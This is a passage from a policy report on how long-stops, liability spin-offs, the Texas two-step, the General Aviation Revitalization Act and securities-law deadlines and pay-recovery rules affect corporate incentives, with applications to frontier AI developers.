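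The growth did make the companies better able to pay. A lawyer told Gormley and Matsa that an accident victim benefits if the driver they are suing wins the lottery. Likewise, workers who fell ill in 2010 could claim against everything their employer had bought since 1990. American workers usually have to claim fixed compensation instead of suing their employer, but they can sue if, for example, the employer ignored a danger it knew about. Paying the money out to shareholders leaves less for sick workers to claim.

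### Spinning off the liability

A company can also put its old liabilities into a new company and give that company's shares to its own shareholders. *Environmental Spinoffs*, by Larcker, Tayan and Baker, describes three chemical businesses that large corporations separated this way.

Monsanto spun off Solutia in 1997 and gave it responsibility for pollution from the chemicals business. This included PCBs, toxic industrial compounds that Monsanto had made in Anniston, Alabama, from 1935 to 1971. Managers there had known since the late 1960s that fish were dying nearby, and they discussed options ranging from stopping production at once to "sell the hell out of them as long as we can". Solutia went bankrupt in 2003. Monsanto set aside $600 million for Solutia's obligations over the next two years and invested another $250 million in the company.

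Kerr-McGee, an oil company, separated its chemicals arm, Tronox, in 2005 and 2006. Tronox had to take on the liabilities of chemical operations that Kerr-McGee had already closed. A would-be buyer had offered $1.2 billion for Tronox without the environmental liabilities and $300 million with them. Three months after the separation, another oil company, Anadarko, agreed to buy Kerr-McGee, now without those liabilities, for $16 billion. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009 and sued, and Anadarko had to pay $5.15 billion.

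DuPont's 2015 spin-off, Chemours, received 19% of DuPont's business lines and two-thirds of its environmental liabilities, along with $4 billion of debt. Chemours sued in 2019, saying that DuPont had estimated the liabilities at one North Carolina site at $2 million when they were closer to $200 million. In 2021 the companies agreed to share the cost of claims over PFAS chemicals, up to $4 billion.

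The parents in these three cases paid a good deal, but only after years of litigation. Two rules make such separations easier when the harm is slow. First, the new company must be solvent on the day of the separation, but its accounts can leave out a liability that nobody can reasonably estimate. DuPont's accountants put no value on claims over PFOA because the possible cost was so large and uncertain. Second, creditors can typically go back only about four years to undo a separation as a fraudulent transfer, meaning one that puts assets out of their reach. Tronox failed within that time, but a spin-off with enough cash to last a decade might put the parent's money out of reach for good.

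These measures did not clean up rivers or make factories safer, and the prospect of a later spin-off can also weaken a firm's reason to take care. Larcker and colleagues cite a study of DuPont by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who concluded that polluting had been profitable for shareholders, even after the cost of the claims, because the cleanup came so long afterwards.

### Splitting a company in Texas

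Texas law allows a company to divide itself into two new ones, split its assets and debts between them as it likes, and then cease to exist. If one of the new companies takes the liabilities and files for bankruptcy, lawyers call the maneuver the Texas two-step. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building-products company, was the first to try it, in 2017. Its asbestos claims went to a new company called Bestwall, while Georgia-Pacific kept most of the operating business and promised to fund the bankruptcy and any trust set up to pay claimants.

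CertainTeed, which sold asbestos products from the 1930s to the 1990s and paid $1.5 billion in asbestos claims between 2002 and 2019, split into two new companies. One, DBMP, received all of the asbestos liabilities, $25 million in cash and a siding business worth an estimated $150 million, according to *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026), a case summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. The other kept the CertainTeed name and everything else, and agreed to pay all of DBMP's asbestos liabilities without limit.

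On paper, the claimants can still reach the same money, but the bankruptcy court has barred suits against both DBMP and the new CertainTeed since DBMP's case began six years ago. Bestwall's case has lasted even longer, and in March Bloomberg Law's *'Two-Step' Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices* (2026) reported no resolution in sight. Many patients with mesothelioma will die before a settlement is reached.

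Courts disagree about whether a company that can pay its debts may use a two-step bankruptcy. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, where both cases are pending, ruled two to one that a solvent company's use of one is not automatically in bad faith. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Delaware, requires financial distress. It dismissed a case that Johnson & Johnson had brought over claims that its talc powder caused cancer, because the company had promised its new subsidiary up to $61.5 billion. Judge Thomas Ambro called the promise "an ATM disguised as a contract", in words that ABI quotes from a later ruling. Johnson & Johnson tried again within hours, with a promise worth about half as much, and lost again. A judge in Houston rejected a third attempt in March 2025, as Reuters reported in *US judge rejects J&J's $10 billion baby powder settlement*,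 and the company went back to fighting the claims in ordinary courts.

Under these rulings, a parent company in the Third Circuit that promises to pay all claims cannot show financial distress, while one that promises too little invites a fraudulent-transfer suit. The Fourth Circuit has been friendlier to companies, but even there the matter isn't settled. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Bestwall case in June 2026. Claimants have since petitioned it over DBMP, and a bankruptcy judge has called for a trial on whether CertainTeed's split was a fraudulent transfer, according to ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*. In November, Law360's *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step* described the disagreement between the appeals courts as the centerpiece of the critics' case.

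### A claim that expired before the disease

Companies do not need any of these devices when the limitation period expires before the disease appears. Hans Moor, a Swiss mechanic, worked with asbestos at a machine factory from 1965 until at least 1978. He was diagnosed with mesothelioma in May 2004, sued his former employer in October 2005 and died two weeks later. His daughters continued the case. Swiss law gave claimants ten years from the harmful act, whether or not they could have known of the injury. His last claim had expired by 1988, 16 years before the diagnosis, and the Swiss courts dismissed the suit.

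In *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that this had violated the family's right of access to a court under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that limitation periods serve legal certainty, but held that where there is scientific proof that a person could not have known of a disease, the law must take that into account when calculating the deadline. Three months later, in the North Carolina groundwater case, the US Supreme Court let a similar cut-off stand.

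The Swiss parliament changed the law in 2018, effective January 2020. People with bodily injuries now have three years from learning of the harm and who caused it, and at most 20 years from the harmful act, up from ten. The government had proposed 30. Even under the new rule, Moor's claim would have expired in 1998, six years before his diagnosis. The longer period also does not revive claims that had expired by 2020. A foundation set up in 2017, with voluntary contributions from industry, pays some victims who have fallen ill since 2006. In 2024 the Strasbourg court found another violation, in the case of a man who had lived beside an asbestos-cement factory as a child and died in 2006.

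The new Swiss period gives employers more reason to care about harms that appear within 20 years, but not about mesothelioma, which typically takes longer to appear. A long-stop affects behavior only if it is longer than the delay before the harm appears, and legislators usually have to set its length before anyone knows the delay.

### What a frontier developer could copy

A frontier developer could put each risky release in a separate company. Suppose it sets up a subsidiary to run an agent that handles payments for small businesses, licenses the model to it, gives it $20 million, and rents it servers. If the agent turns out in 2034 to have been leaking account details for years, customers may be able to recover only what is left of the $20 million. Setting up the subsidiary before anyone has been harmed is also safer for the parent than a later spin-off, because there are no existing claims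 to avoid, although a court might still object if the subsidiary never had enough money for the risks it ran. Akey and Appel found that chemical plants polluted more once their parents were better protected from liability, which suggests that the subsidiary would also take less care.

The arrangement would protect a developer less than it protects a chemical company that contracts out a dirty process. A flaw in a model usually comes from its training and testing, and the parent does both. An injured customer could therefore sue the parent for its own carelessness, without showing that it abused the subsidiary's corporate form. Training a frontier model costs too much for small companies to take over, but a developer could leave uses such as drug dosing or debt collection to small firms that build on its model and agree by contract to bear the claims.

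A developer may be able to move its value out of the company more easily than a manufacturer can, because much of that value is in its staff and code, which can move in weeks. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a startup that trained its own large models, and paid to license its technology. Inflection continued as a much smaller business. There is no sign that anyone did this to escape liability, but a developer facing large claims could arrange something similar. A developer with strong prospects would have less reason to do so, for the same reason that the owners of the profitable chemical plant would keep it open.

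To buy steady, unrelated businesses, a developer needs shares that investors want, and a troubled developer may not have them. Google's AI laboratory already belongs to a group with large advertising income, so people harmed by its models would have far more to claim against than harmed customers of an independent startup.

AI developers would find the asbestos trusts hardest to copy. Congress limited the part of the Bankruptcy Code that allows them to asbestos, and in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that in other cases a bankruptcy plan can't free people or companies that are not themselves bankrupt from claims unless the claimants consent. A developer that split itself in Texas could put its liabilities into bankruptcy, but it could not get the same permanent protection for the company that kept the models without the consent of the people it had harmed. If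 the harm was slow to appear, many of them would not yet know they had been harmed.

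## Small aircraft: an 18-year cut-off on suits against makers

The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* ended most suits against makers of small aircraft over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the maker delivered the aircraft to the first buyer or to a dealer. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying a scheduled passenger service, such as private planes, trainers and sightseeing helicopters. This long-stop overrides any state law that would allow a later suit. The act also covered aircraft that makers had sold decades earlier, unless someone had already sued. It therefore cancelled liability for things companies had already done, whereas Superfund and the discovery rules for asbestos had extended it.

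### Suits over every plane ever built

Cessna and Piper had been building planes since 1927 and Beech since 1932, and before the act they could face a suit over any of them. Thousands of small planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Courts had also begun to adopt strict product liability, first in California in 1963 and soon after in other states.

Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, reports that the industry's product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, but for the next eight years it spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits, at least one of them over a 47-year-old plane. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Beech studied 203 crashes of its aircraft and reported that federal investigators had not blamed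 any of them on design or manufacture, yet it spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

Four months after the act passed, Cessna decided to build a new factory, which opened in July 1996. Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995. By 2001 the industry was selling about 3,000 aircraft a year, roughly three times as many as in 1994 but only a sixth as many as in 1978. One manufacturer defended about 900 suits in its worst year in the early 1980s and 80 in 2001. Part of that fall probably came from the slump in sales, which left fewer young planes to sue over. Cessna's general counsel estimated in 1997 that new suits had dropped to less than half their average for the five years before the act.

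Trial lawyers told Congress that liability was a minor cause of the slump. They blamed recessions, a glut of planes built in the late 1970s, a falling number of pilots, and the makers' preference for more profitable business jets. Cessna's chairman said that unlimited exposure to lawsuits was the only reason the company had closed its lines. Cessna's quick return to production supports his claim, although the company had also promised to reopen when it lobbied for the law and had a reason to keep its word. Closing the lines spared Cessna only the liability that new planes would have added, not suits over planes it had already sold, so the old planes alone can't explain the closure.

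### Pilots became more careful

The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the act to study how the right to sue affects accidents. When a law moves the cost of accidents from makers to customers, both usually change their behavior, and accident figures can't separate the two effects. Here the makers had designed the planes long before the act, and a manufacturer typically builds the same model for years. The owner of a plane built in 1975 lost the right to sue as soon as the act passed, while the owner of an otherwise identical plane built in 1980 kept that right until 1998. If the older plane had fewer accidents than its age would predict, its design could not be the reason.

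In a 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok make this comparison in two ways, using federal registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003. The first uses the change in 1994, when about 65% of the fleet passed the cut-off at once, and measures how accident risk changed for planes over 18 relative to younger ones, after allowing for age, model, year of manufacture and the general trend. The second uses only planes that turned 18 between 1995 and 2003. In both, the probability of an accident in a given year fell by about 11%. The fall disappeared when they reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, which suggests that turning 18 did not matter before the cut-off existed. A stricter comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 16%, but there were so few accidents that this could have been chance.

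The main estimate in the final version of the study, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), was a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. Tabarrok gives this figure in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) and attributes most of the fall to modest reductions in how much people flew and changes in how they flew.

In the working paper, average flying hours fell by about 8% for planes whose owners could no longer sue, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Owners retired old planes sooner, cutting the share in active use by about 5%. The share of hours flown at night fell by about two-thirds, from an average of 13%. These figures come from surveys that ended in 1996, so they cover only two years after the act.

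The act's effect on precautions was harder to measure, because records of seat belt use and flight plans cover only planes that crashed, and careful pilots crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, reasoning that these are closer to random. Among these accidents, the act raised the chance that the crew was wearing seat belts by about 5 percentage points, that the pilot had filed a flight plan by 13 points, and that the plane had passed an inspection within the past year by 14 points.

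The working paper found that only minor accidents declined when the right to sue was lost, which fits the idea that pilots already had strong reasons to avoid fatal ones. The published paper found declines in both minor and major accidents that involved no mechanical failure. This difference makes the effect on serious crashes less certain than the effect on accidents as a whole.

### Did the long tail improve the planes?

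Helland and Tabarrok's results concern the care taken by owners and pilots. Their method deliberately holds the makers' care fixed, so it cannot show whether Cessna designed a safer plane in 1970 because it expected to be sued over it in 2000, or whether it has designed less safe ones since 1994. They also caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have a lot of safety information, so customers in other industries might respond differently.

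Comparing planes designed before and after 1994 would not settle the matter either, since engines, electronics and pilot training changed too. The effect might also be small, because the act left makers liable for a new plane's first 18 years. To a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $10 million judgment 19 years away is equivalent to paying about $1.6 million today. Liability after year 18 is therefore a weak incentive to design a safer plane, although it can cost the company a great deal across tens of thousands of old planes.

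Design can also affect only some accidents. GAO's *General Aviation*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that pilot error played a part in 80% of fatal accidents between 1994 and 1998 and mechanical failure in 13%. But poor design can contribute to pilot error. Critics of the act pointed to the Cessna 210, whose fuel system had contributed to pilots overestimating their fuel and running out. A better fuel system might have prevented some accidents that investigators recorded as the pilot's fault.

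Liability can delay safer designs. Unison Industries, which made ignition systems for small planes, was developing an electronic replacement before 1985 but decided not to sell it. An executive later told a Senate subcommittee that the new product would have led lawyers to question the soundness of the older ones, which were still in use on planes of every age. Unison brought out an electronic system after the act passed, and said it would not have invested the $3 million otherwise. This account comes from a single company that benefited from the law, but the reasoning applies to any firm with many old products still in use.

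Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found greater harm to safety. Makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which Nelson and Drews blame for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. People kept flying old planes instead, and the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% from 1981 to 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often and kill more people. The size of this effect depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability, and the trial lawyers' list of other causes remains a fair objection. But the study measures how liability changes which planes people fly, which Helland and Tabarrok's method leaves out.

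### Who can still sue after 18 years

Pilots' associations supported the act, even though pilots were the most likely to lose by it. In a survey cited in Congress, 92% of pilots were in favor, many because they believed lawsuits were making planes expensive and holding back new technology. Congress kept the right to sue for people who had not accepted this trade-off, including patients on medical flights and anyone hurt outside the aircraft. It also left makers bound by any written warranty longer than 18 years.

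A long-stop for AI could make the same distinction. The clinic in the earlier example chose the dosing software and could test it, replace it or stop using it, so losing its claim after ten years might make it more careful. The patient had no such choice and probably didn't know the software existed.

Under the last exception, the long-stop does not protect a maker that knowingly misrepresented or withheld information it had to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, if that information concerned the cause of the accident. Rodriguez describes a suit over a Bell helicopter built in 1976 that crashed in 1998 when part of its tail rotor failed, killing four people. In 1989 Bell had asked the FAA to let operators wait 5,000 hours between maintenance of that part, up from 4,000, without mentioning that the part had been involved in at least five military helicopter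 crashes. A California appeals court let the suit go ahead.

The exception matters because 18 years may not be long enough for a defect to come to light if the company keeps denying it. Beech took more than 25 years to acknowledge a weakness in the tail of its V-tail Bonanza. Rodriguez thinks the exception would have covered Beech's conduct, but victims have to know specific facts about what the company told the regulator, and when. In a recent Hawaii case, a family's accusations failed because they were too vague. The exception is for withholding required information, so it would rarely apply to AI developers if they had no duty to tell a regulator about dangerous faults.

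### When a new part or a new manual restarts the clock

A replacement part has its own 18-year period, starting on the day it is installed. The new period covers only claims that the part caused the harm, so installing a new rotor blade does not reopen claims about the fuel tank.

In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter Corporation* (2000), the Ninth Circuit considered whether revising a flight manual could restart the 18-year clock. A helicopter sold in 1974 ran out of usable fuel over Saipan in 1997 and crashed, killing the pilot and a passenger. The pilot had not known that the last two gallons in the tanks were unusable. The plaintiffs could no longer sue over the tanks, so they sued over the manual, which Enstrom had revised several times without adding a warning. The court held that the manual was part of the helicopter because federal rules require makers to supply one. However, a revision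 restarts the clock only if it substantively changed or deleted the relevant instructions and the plaintiffs claim that this caused the crash, so changing the typeface or rewriting an unrelated chapter is not enough.

The law firm Reed Smith (2001) warned that the ruling would give makers a reason to stop revising manuals when they learned something new from accidents. Later rulings have preserved that incentive by protecting makers that leave their manuals unchanged. In *Schiewe v. Cessna Aircraft Co*, a Cessna sold in 1980 caught fire in 2010, allegedly because of an electrical short. Cessna had designed a cap for the exposed terminal and listed it in its 1983 parts catalog, but never mentioned it in the service manual. A mechanic testified that he had seen the cap in the catalog and left it off because the manual did not call for it. In 2024 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled that failing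 to update a manual does not restart the 18-year period, since otherwise makers would have to keep checking manuals for old planes forever. In April 2026 the Texas Supreme Court took the same approach in a case about a Bell helicopter, according to Justia's *Aviation Opinion Summaries*, because Bell had not revised the disputed instruction since 1997.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, now has a different rule for physical parts. A Robinson helicopter delivered on December 8, 2000 broke up over Kailua, Hawaii, in April 2019, killing all three people aboard. Mechanics had replaced its main rotor hub and blades with identical parts on December 14, 2018, six days after the 18 years ran out. The family of Ryan McAuliffe, one of the passengers, argued that the design had been too light all along. The court held by two votes to one in *McAuliffe v. Robinson Helicopter Co* (April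 2026) that identical replacement parts restart the 18-year period, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the new parts had caused the crash. Judge Friedland, dissenting, thought the Caldwell ruling required a material change. Justice Kagan gave Robinson until October 13 to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

AI developers revise models after release much as aircraft makers revise manuals, often to correct a danger they have just learned about. Suppose the developer of the dosing model discovers the errors in 2034, three years before its ten-year long-stop expires. If it retrains the model and the correction is incomplete, a patient injured in 2040 could blame the new version and sue under a new ten-year period, whereas the same patient would have no claim if the developer had left the model alone. A complete correction carries no such risk, so the rule mainly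 discourages repairs that a developer is unsure will work. Doing nothing also carries a legal risk until 2037, because patients injured in the meantime can show that the company knew about the errors. That risk shrinks as the deadline approaches, so the temptation to leave a flaw alone grows.

Models also lack separate parts. A mechanic can point to a new rotor blade, but retraining can change numbers throughout a model. If a 2033 update made the model more polite but left the dosing errors unchanged, a court following the Caldwell ruling could treat it like a rewritten manual chapter on an unrelated subject and keep counting from 2027. A court following the McAuliffe ruling could treat the updated model as a replacement with the same flaw and count from 2033. The Ninth Circuit judges reconciled the two rulings by distinguishing a revision from a replacement, but a software update fits either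 description. Legislators writing a long-stop for AI would have to decide whether such an update restarts the period. The EU restarts its period when a maker substantially modifies a product.

Which updates restart the clock affects how long a developer has reason to look for old flaws. If every new version does, a company that updates its model every few months never reaches the cut-off while it is still selling the model. If only changes relevant to the flaw do, a ten-year cut-off can bar suits over a 2027 flaw from 2037, even if the company is still selling the model that contains it.

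## Securities law: fixed windows for suits, rescission and pay recovery

American securities law governs what companies tell the people who buy their shares and bonds, so it can punish a developer for misdescribing a danger to investors but not for creating the danger. It began to matter more for frontier developers in 2026, when SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public. Almost every claim under it has a long-stop, a final deadline that runs from the false statement or the sale. Congress and the courts have moved several of these deadlines since 1991, sometimes for conduct that had already ended.

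### How long investors and the government can sue

The table's last column shows when each claim would expire if, in November 2026, a company made a false statement in a prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public.

| Claim | Time from discovery | Long-stop | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fraud suit, 1991 to 2002 | 1 year | 3 years from violation | Rule replaced |
| Private fraud suit, since July 2002 | 2 years | 5 years from violation | November 2031 |
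| Misstatement in offering documents | 1 year | 3 years from offering or sale | November 2029 |
| Government penalties | None | 5 years from violation | November 2031 |
| Government recovery of profits, since 2021 | None | 5 years from violation | November 2031 |
| The same, for knowing fraud | None | 10 years from violation | November 2036 |

Investors bring most fraud suits under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which bans deception in securities trading. Judges inferred a right to sue that Congress had not written into the section, and they borrowed time limits from state law, so the deadline varied by state. In *Lampf v. Gilbertson* (1991), the Supreme Court set a single limit of one year from discovery and three from the violation, taken from other parts of the 1934 act. The Justice Department had argued for five years, the period Congress had chosen for some insider-trading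 suits.

The ruling applied to suits already in court and ended many of them. Six months later, Congress ordered judges to reinstate the ones they had dismissed. The Supreme Court struck down that order in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), because Congress can't reopen a case that the federal courts have finally decided. Congress can still revive an expired claim if no federal court has finally dismissed it.

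Congress lengthened both periods in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which it passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. An investor has two years from discovering the facts or five years from the violation to sue, whichever ends first, according to the text on GovInfo. The act did not say whether the longer periods revived claims that had expired under the old ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that they did, because many victims of recent frauds would otherwise have no remedy. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed. It reasoned that revival would increase defendants' liability for past conduct when they reasonably believed they were safe from suit, as New England Biz Law Update (2004) reported. Most other appeals courts that considered the question also refused to revive expired claims, according to *Darn Your SOX*,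 an article that argues they were wrong.

Several doctrines can pause or excuse the two-year period, including estoppel, which stops defendants from relying on a delay they caused (Kaufman and Wunderlich, 2021). Courts do not apply such doctrines to long-stops, as vLex's *Securities Litigation Issues, Part One* explains. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, lost a claim for this reason. It had bought Lehman Brothers securities in 2007 and 2008 and was covered by another investor's class action. CalPERS filed its own suit in 2011, and in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the class action had not paused the three-year long-stop.

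The government has five years from the conduct to seek penalties, even if it discovers the violation later. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the SEC sued fund managers in 2008 for favoring one client until 2002, and argued that it could not have found out sooner. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the five years ran from the conduct, because a private victim may have no reason to suspect fraud, whereas the SEC's job is to look for it. Velikonja (2020), in *Public Enforcement After Kokesh*, calls this a legal fiction because it assumes that the government should discover every violation on the day it happens.

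The SEC can also make wrongdoers hand over their profits, a remedy called disgorgement. Most people assumed it had no time limit until *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), in which the Supreme Court applied the five-year limit on penalties to it. According to FindLaw's summary, a court had ordered Charles Kokesh to repay $34.9 million for conduct that began in 1995. The ruling let him keep most of that money.

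In January 2021 Congress partly reversed that ruling in a military spending act. The SEC now has five years to recover profits, or ten if the violation requires proof of intent. It also has ten years to seek injunctions and industry bars, according to the National Law Review's *Congress Passes NDAA Legislation Extending SEC’s Disgorgement Powers* (2021). The limit on penalties remained five years, as NYU's *SEC Disgorgement Authority Would Expand in National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) noted. This time Congress stated that the longer periods applied to cases already pending. Regulation Tomorrow's *Congress expands SEC disgorgement authority* (2021) predicted that defendants in those cases would challenge the change.

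### Did the longer window reduce misreporting?

There seems to be no study that isolates the effect of the 2002 extension on misreporting. Sarbanes-Oxley also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, created a regulator for auditors and required companies to test their internal controls. The main difficulty in separating the extension's effect from those of the other changes is that the longer window covered every listed company at once, leaving no similar group for comparison. By contrast, economists could study the new rules on independent directors by comparing companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the act, urges policymakers to design future reforms so that researchers can measure their effects.

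Buckberg and Miller (2003), in *Has Anything Changed?*, found little change in the number of securities class actions or in how they ended during the act's first year. That was too early to show the effect of the longer time limit, because the courts refused to revive expired claims and so no suit could reach back a full five years until the summer of 2004. Investors also tend to sue soon after bad news lowers the share price, so the extra years matter mainly for frauds that stay hidden for a long time.

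The number of restatements (corrections to a company's published accounts) does not settle the question either. It rose 66% to 1,600 in 2005, peaked at 1,784 in 2006 and fell to a ten-year low in 2009, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The peak came soon after companies started testing their internal controls, which probably uncovered old errors. A rise can therefore reflect more careful accounting, and a fall could have many causes besides the threat of lawsuits.

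The closest evidence concerns the government's window. Brown, Gale and Huffman (2018), in *Kokesh v. SEC*, examined share prices around the Kokesh ruling and a 2018 ruling that also weakened the SEC. Prices fell significantly after both, although shareholders usually bear the cost when the SEC collects money from a company. Brown and colleagues interpret the falls as shareholders believing that weaker enforcement makes the average company less valuable. The method works only if a ruling surprises investors, and Velikonja thought the Kokesh outcome was unsurprising after the judges' hostile questions at the hearing. Share prices also reflect what investors expect companies to do, which may differ from what they do.

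Velikonja studied 8,197 SEC cases filed between 2010 and 2018 to estimate what the agency would have lost if the Kokesh rule had applied all along. Between 20% and 80% of the recovered profits were at risk, depending on how broadly courts read the ruling. Velikonja nevertheless concluded that the ruling did not substantially weaken deterrence. It most clearly benefited individuals who ran long frauds against small investors, and some of these fraudsters may be impossible to deter. A large company also has to consider penalties, private suits and its reputation, so giving the SEC a few more years to recover profits may add little deterrence.

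### Undoing a sale or a contract

A company must register an offering of securities with the SEC unless an exemption applies, most often one for private sales to wealthy or professional investors. Under section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act of 1933, someone who bought securities that the company should have registered can return them and get the price back with interest, less any income received. This remedy, called rescission, cancels the sale instead of awarding damages. The buyer has one year from the violation to sue and does not have to show that the company lied or was careless.

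Suppose a startup sells $100 million of shares to investors who don't qualify for a private sale. The investors will keep the shares if the business does well, but if the shares fall to $30 million within the year, they can return them, and the startup owes $100 million plus interest when it probably can't pay. Before its 2004 listing, Google offered to buy back shares and options it had issued without registration, but the recipients had little reason to accept because the shares were by then worth far more. The rule is strong despite its short deadline, because a lawyer can check in advance whether each buyer qualifies, and a company that skips the check may have to pay within months.

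Section 29(b) of the 1934 act extends the idea to other contracts, making a contract that violates the act void as regards the violator's rights. In *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970), the Supreme Court read "void" as voidable, so the contract stands unless the innocent party cancels it. By contrast, the UK treats unapproved takeovers of AI companies as void from the start, whether or not anyone objects. Section 29(b) also protects outsiders, such as lenders, who acquired rights under the contract without knowing of the violation.

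People have mostly used the section against unregistered brokers. In *Regional Properties v. Financial and Real Estate Consulting* (1982), the Fifth Circuit held that property developers could invoke it against a consultant who had sold partnership interests for them without registering as a broker. An AI startup that promised an unregistered middleman 2% of a $1 billion funding round might likewise be able to refuse to pay the $20 million, even though the middleman had found the investors.

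The section requires claims over certain broker misconduct to be brought within one year of discovery and three years of the violation, and courts have generally applied the same limits to other claims under it. A short period makes sense for cancelling a contract, because after ten years the money would be spent and other people would have made plans that depended on the contract. The threat of cancellation also mostly deters the party that might lose the contract, which here is the middleman, not the startup.

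### Taking back executives' pay

The company or its insurer, rather than the executives who made the decision, usually pays for damages and rescission. Sarbanes-Oxley partly addressed this in 2002. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must return any bonuses, and any profits from selling its shares, that they received in the year after the false accounts came out. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that it applies even if someone else committed the misconduct.

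Congress ordered a broader rule in 2010, and the SEC adopted it in 2022. Since December 2023, every company listed on an American exchange has needed a policy for recovering excess bonuses from its current and former executive officers after a restatement. The policy covers the three financial years before the company had to restate. If an executive's bonus is 1% of profits, and the company corrects its reported profits from $500 million to $400 million, the executive must repay $1 million of the $5 million bonus, even if the mistake was an honest one in a department the executive did not run. The company can't insure the executive against the loss, and the directors can waive repayment only in narrow circumstances, such as when recovery would cost more than it would bring in.

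Before the rule, many companies had adopted recovery policies voluntarily. In a 2012 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu found that restatements fell after companies adopted these policies. Auditors also reported fewer weaknesses in the companies' controls and charged lower fees. Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin (2013) compared adopters with similar companies that had no policy and found that the adopters' financial reporting improved. Neither study can fully rule out that companies adopted the policies while cleaning up their accounting for other reasons.

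Fewer restatements could also mean that executives had become more reluctant to admit errors. In a 2015 experiment by Jonathan Pyzoha, financial executives were less willing to accept a restatement when more of their pay depended on results and so was open to recovery. A high-quality auditor reduced this reluctance.

In 2015, the same four researchers who had found fewer restatements in 2012 reported in *The Accounting Review* that managers at companies with recovery policies relied less on accounting judgments, such as an optimistic estimate of unpaid bills, to reach profit targets. The managers relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions can damage the business, but they can't trigger repayment because they don't make the accounts wrong. The total amount of earnings management did not fall.

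Safety testing at a frontier AI developer is also a cost that managers can cut to reach a profit target. If executives risk losing their bonuses over accounting errors but not over skipped tests, the rule could make cutting tests slightly more tempting.

The rule also applies to safety only indirectly. It covers only bonuses that depend on financial results or the share price, so an executive who earned a bonus for meeting a safety target would keep it even if the company had falsified the test results. A false statement about safety would matter only if it led to wrong accounts, for example because the developer had hidden claims against it that it should have recorded as a cost. An injury that nobody knew about would not make the accounts wrong.

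The three years also count back from the restatement, not from the decision that caused the harm. If the maker of the dosing model had to restate its accounts in 2034, the rule would cover pay for 2031 to 2033. Executives who approved the release in 2027 and left in 2029 would keep all their pay. The founders of a young company may also have most of their wealth in shares they received before it listed, and the rule does not cover those shares.

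### What a listed developer says about safety

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and listed on Nasdaq in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which has its own AI division, had raised $75 billion in June. The periods in the table that are still in force all cover safety statements in the two companies' offering documents, and the pay-recovery rule applies to both. Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, so the rules on offering documents affect them only when they issue new securities.

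OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December. Until it lists, neither the pay-recovery rule nor the special rules on misstatements in public offerings apply to it. But section 10(b) also covers private sales, and OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion in a funding round. Investors who join the round could sue if OpenAI deceived them about safety, and the SEC could seek penalties and the return of profits.

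Anthropic's filing warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought it still played down the danger considerably (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). An investor who wanted to sue over this would need to identify a false statement or an omitted fact that the company had to disclose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions a commitment to AI safety and responsibility, but courts usually dismiss suits over language that general. A claim to have run a particular test before a release would be easier to attack, because the test records could disprove it.

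If such a claim appeared in the offering documents and mattered to investors, Anthropic would be strictly liable. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares could avoid liability by proving that they had investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to ask for the test records before the sale. Damages couldn't exceed the offering price, about $81 billion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand when it filed, so it has money to pay such a claim, although it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

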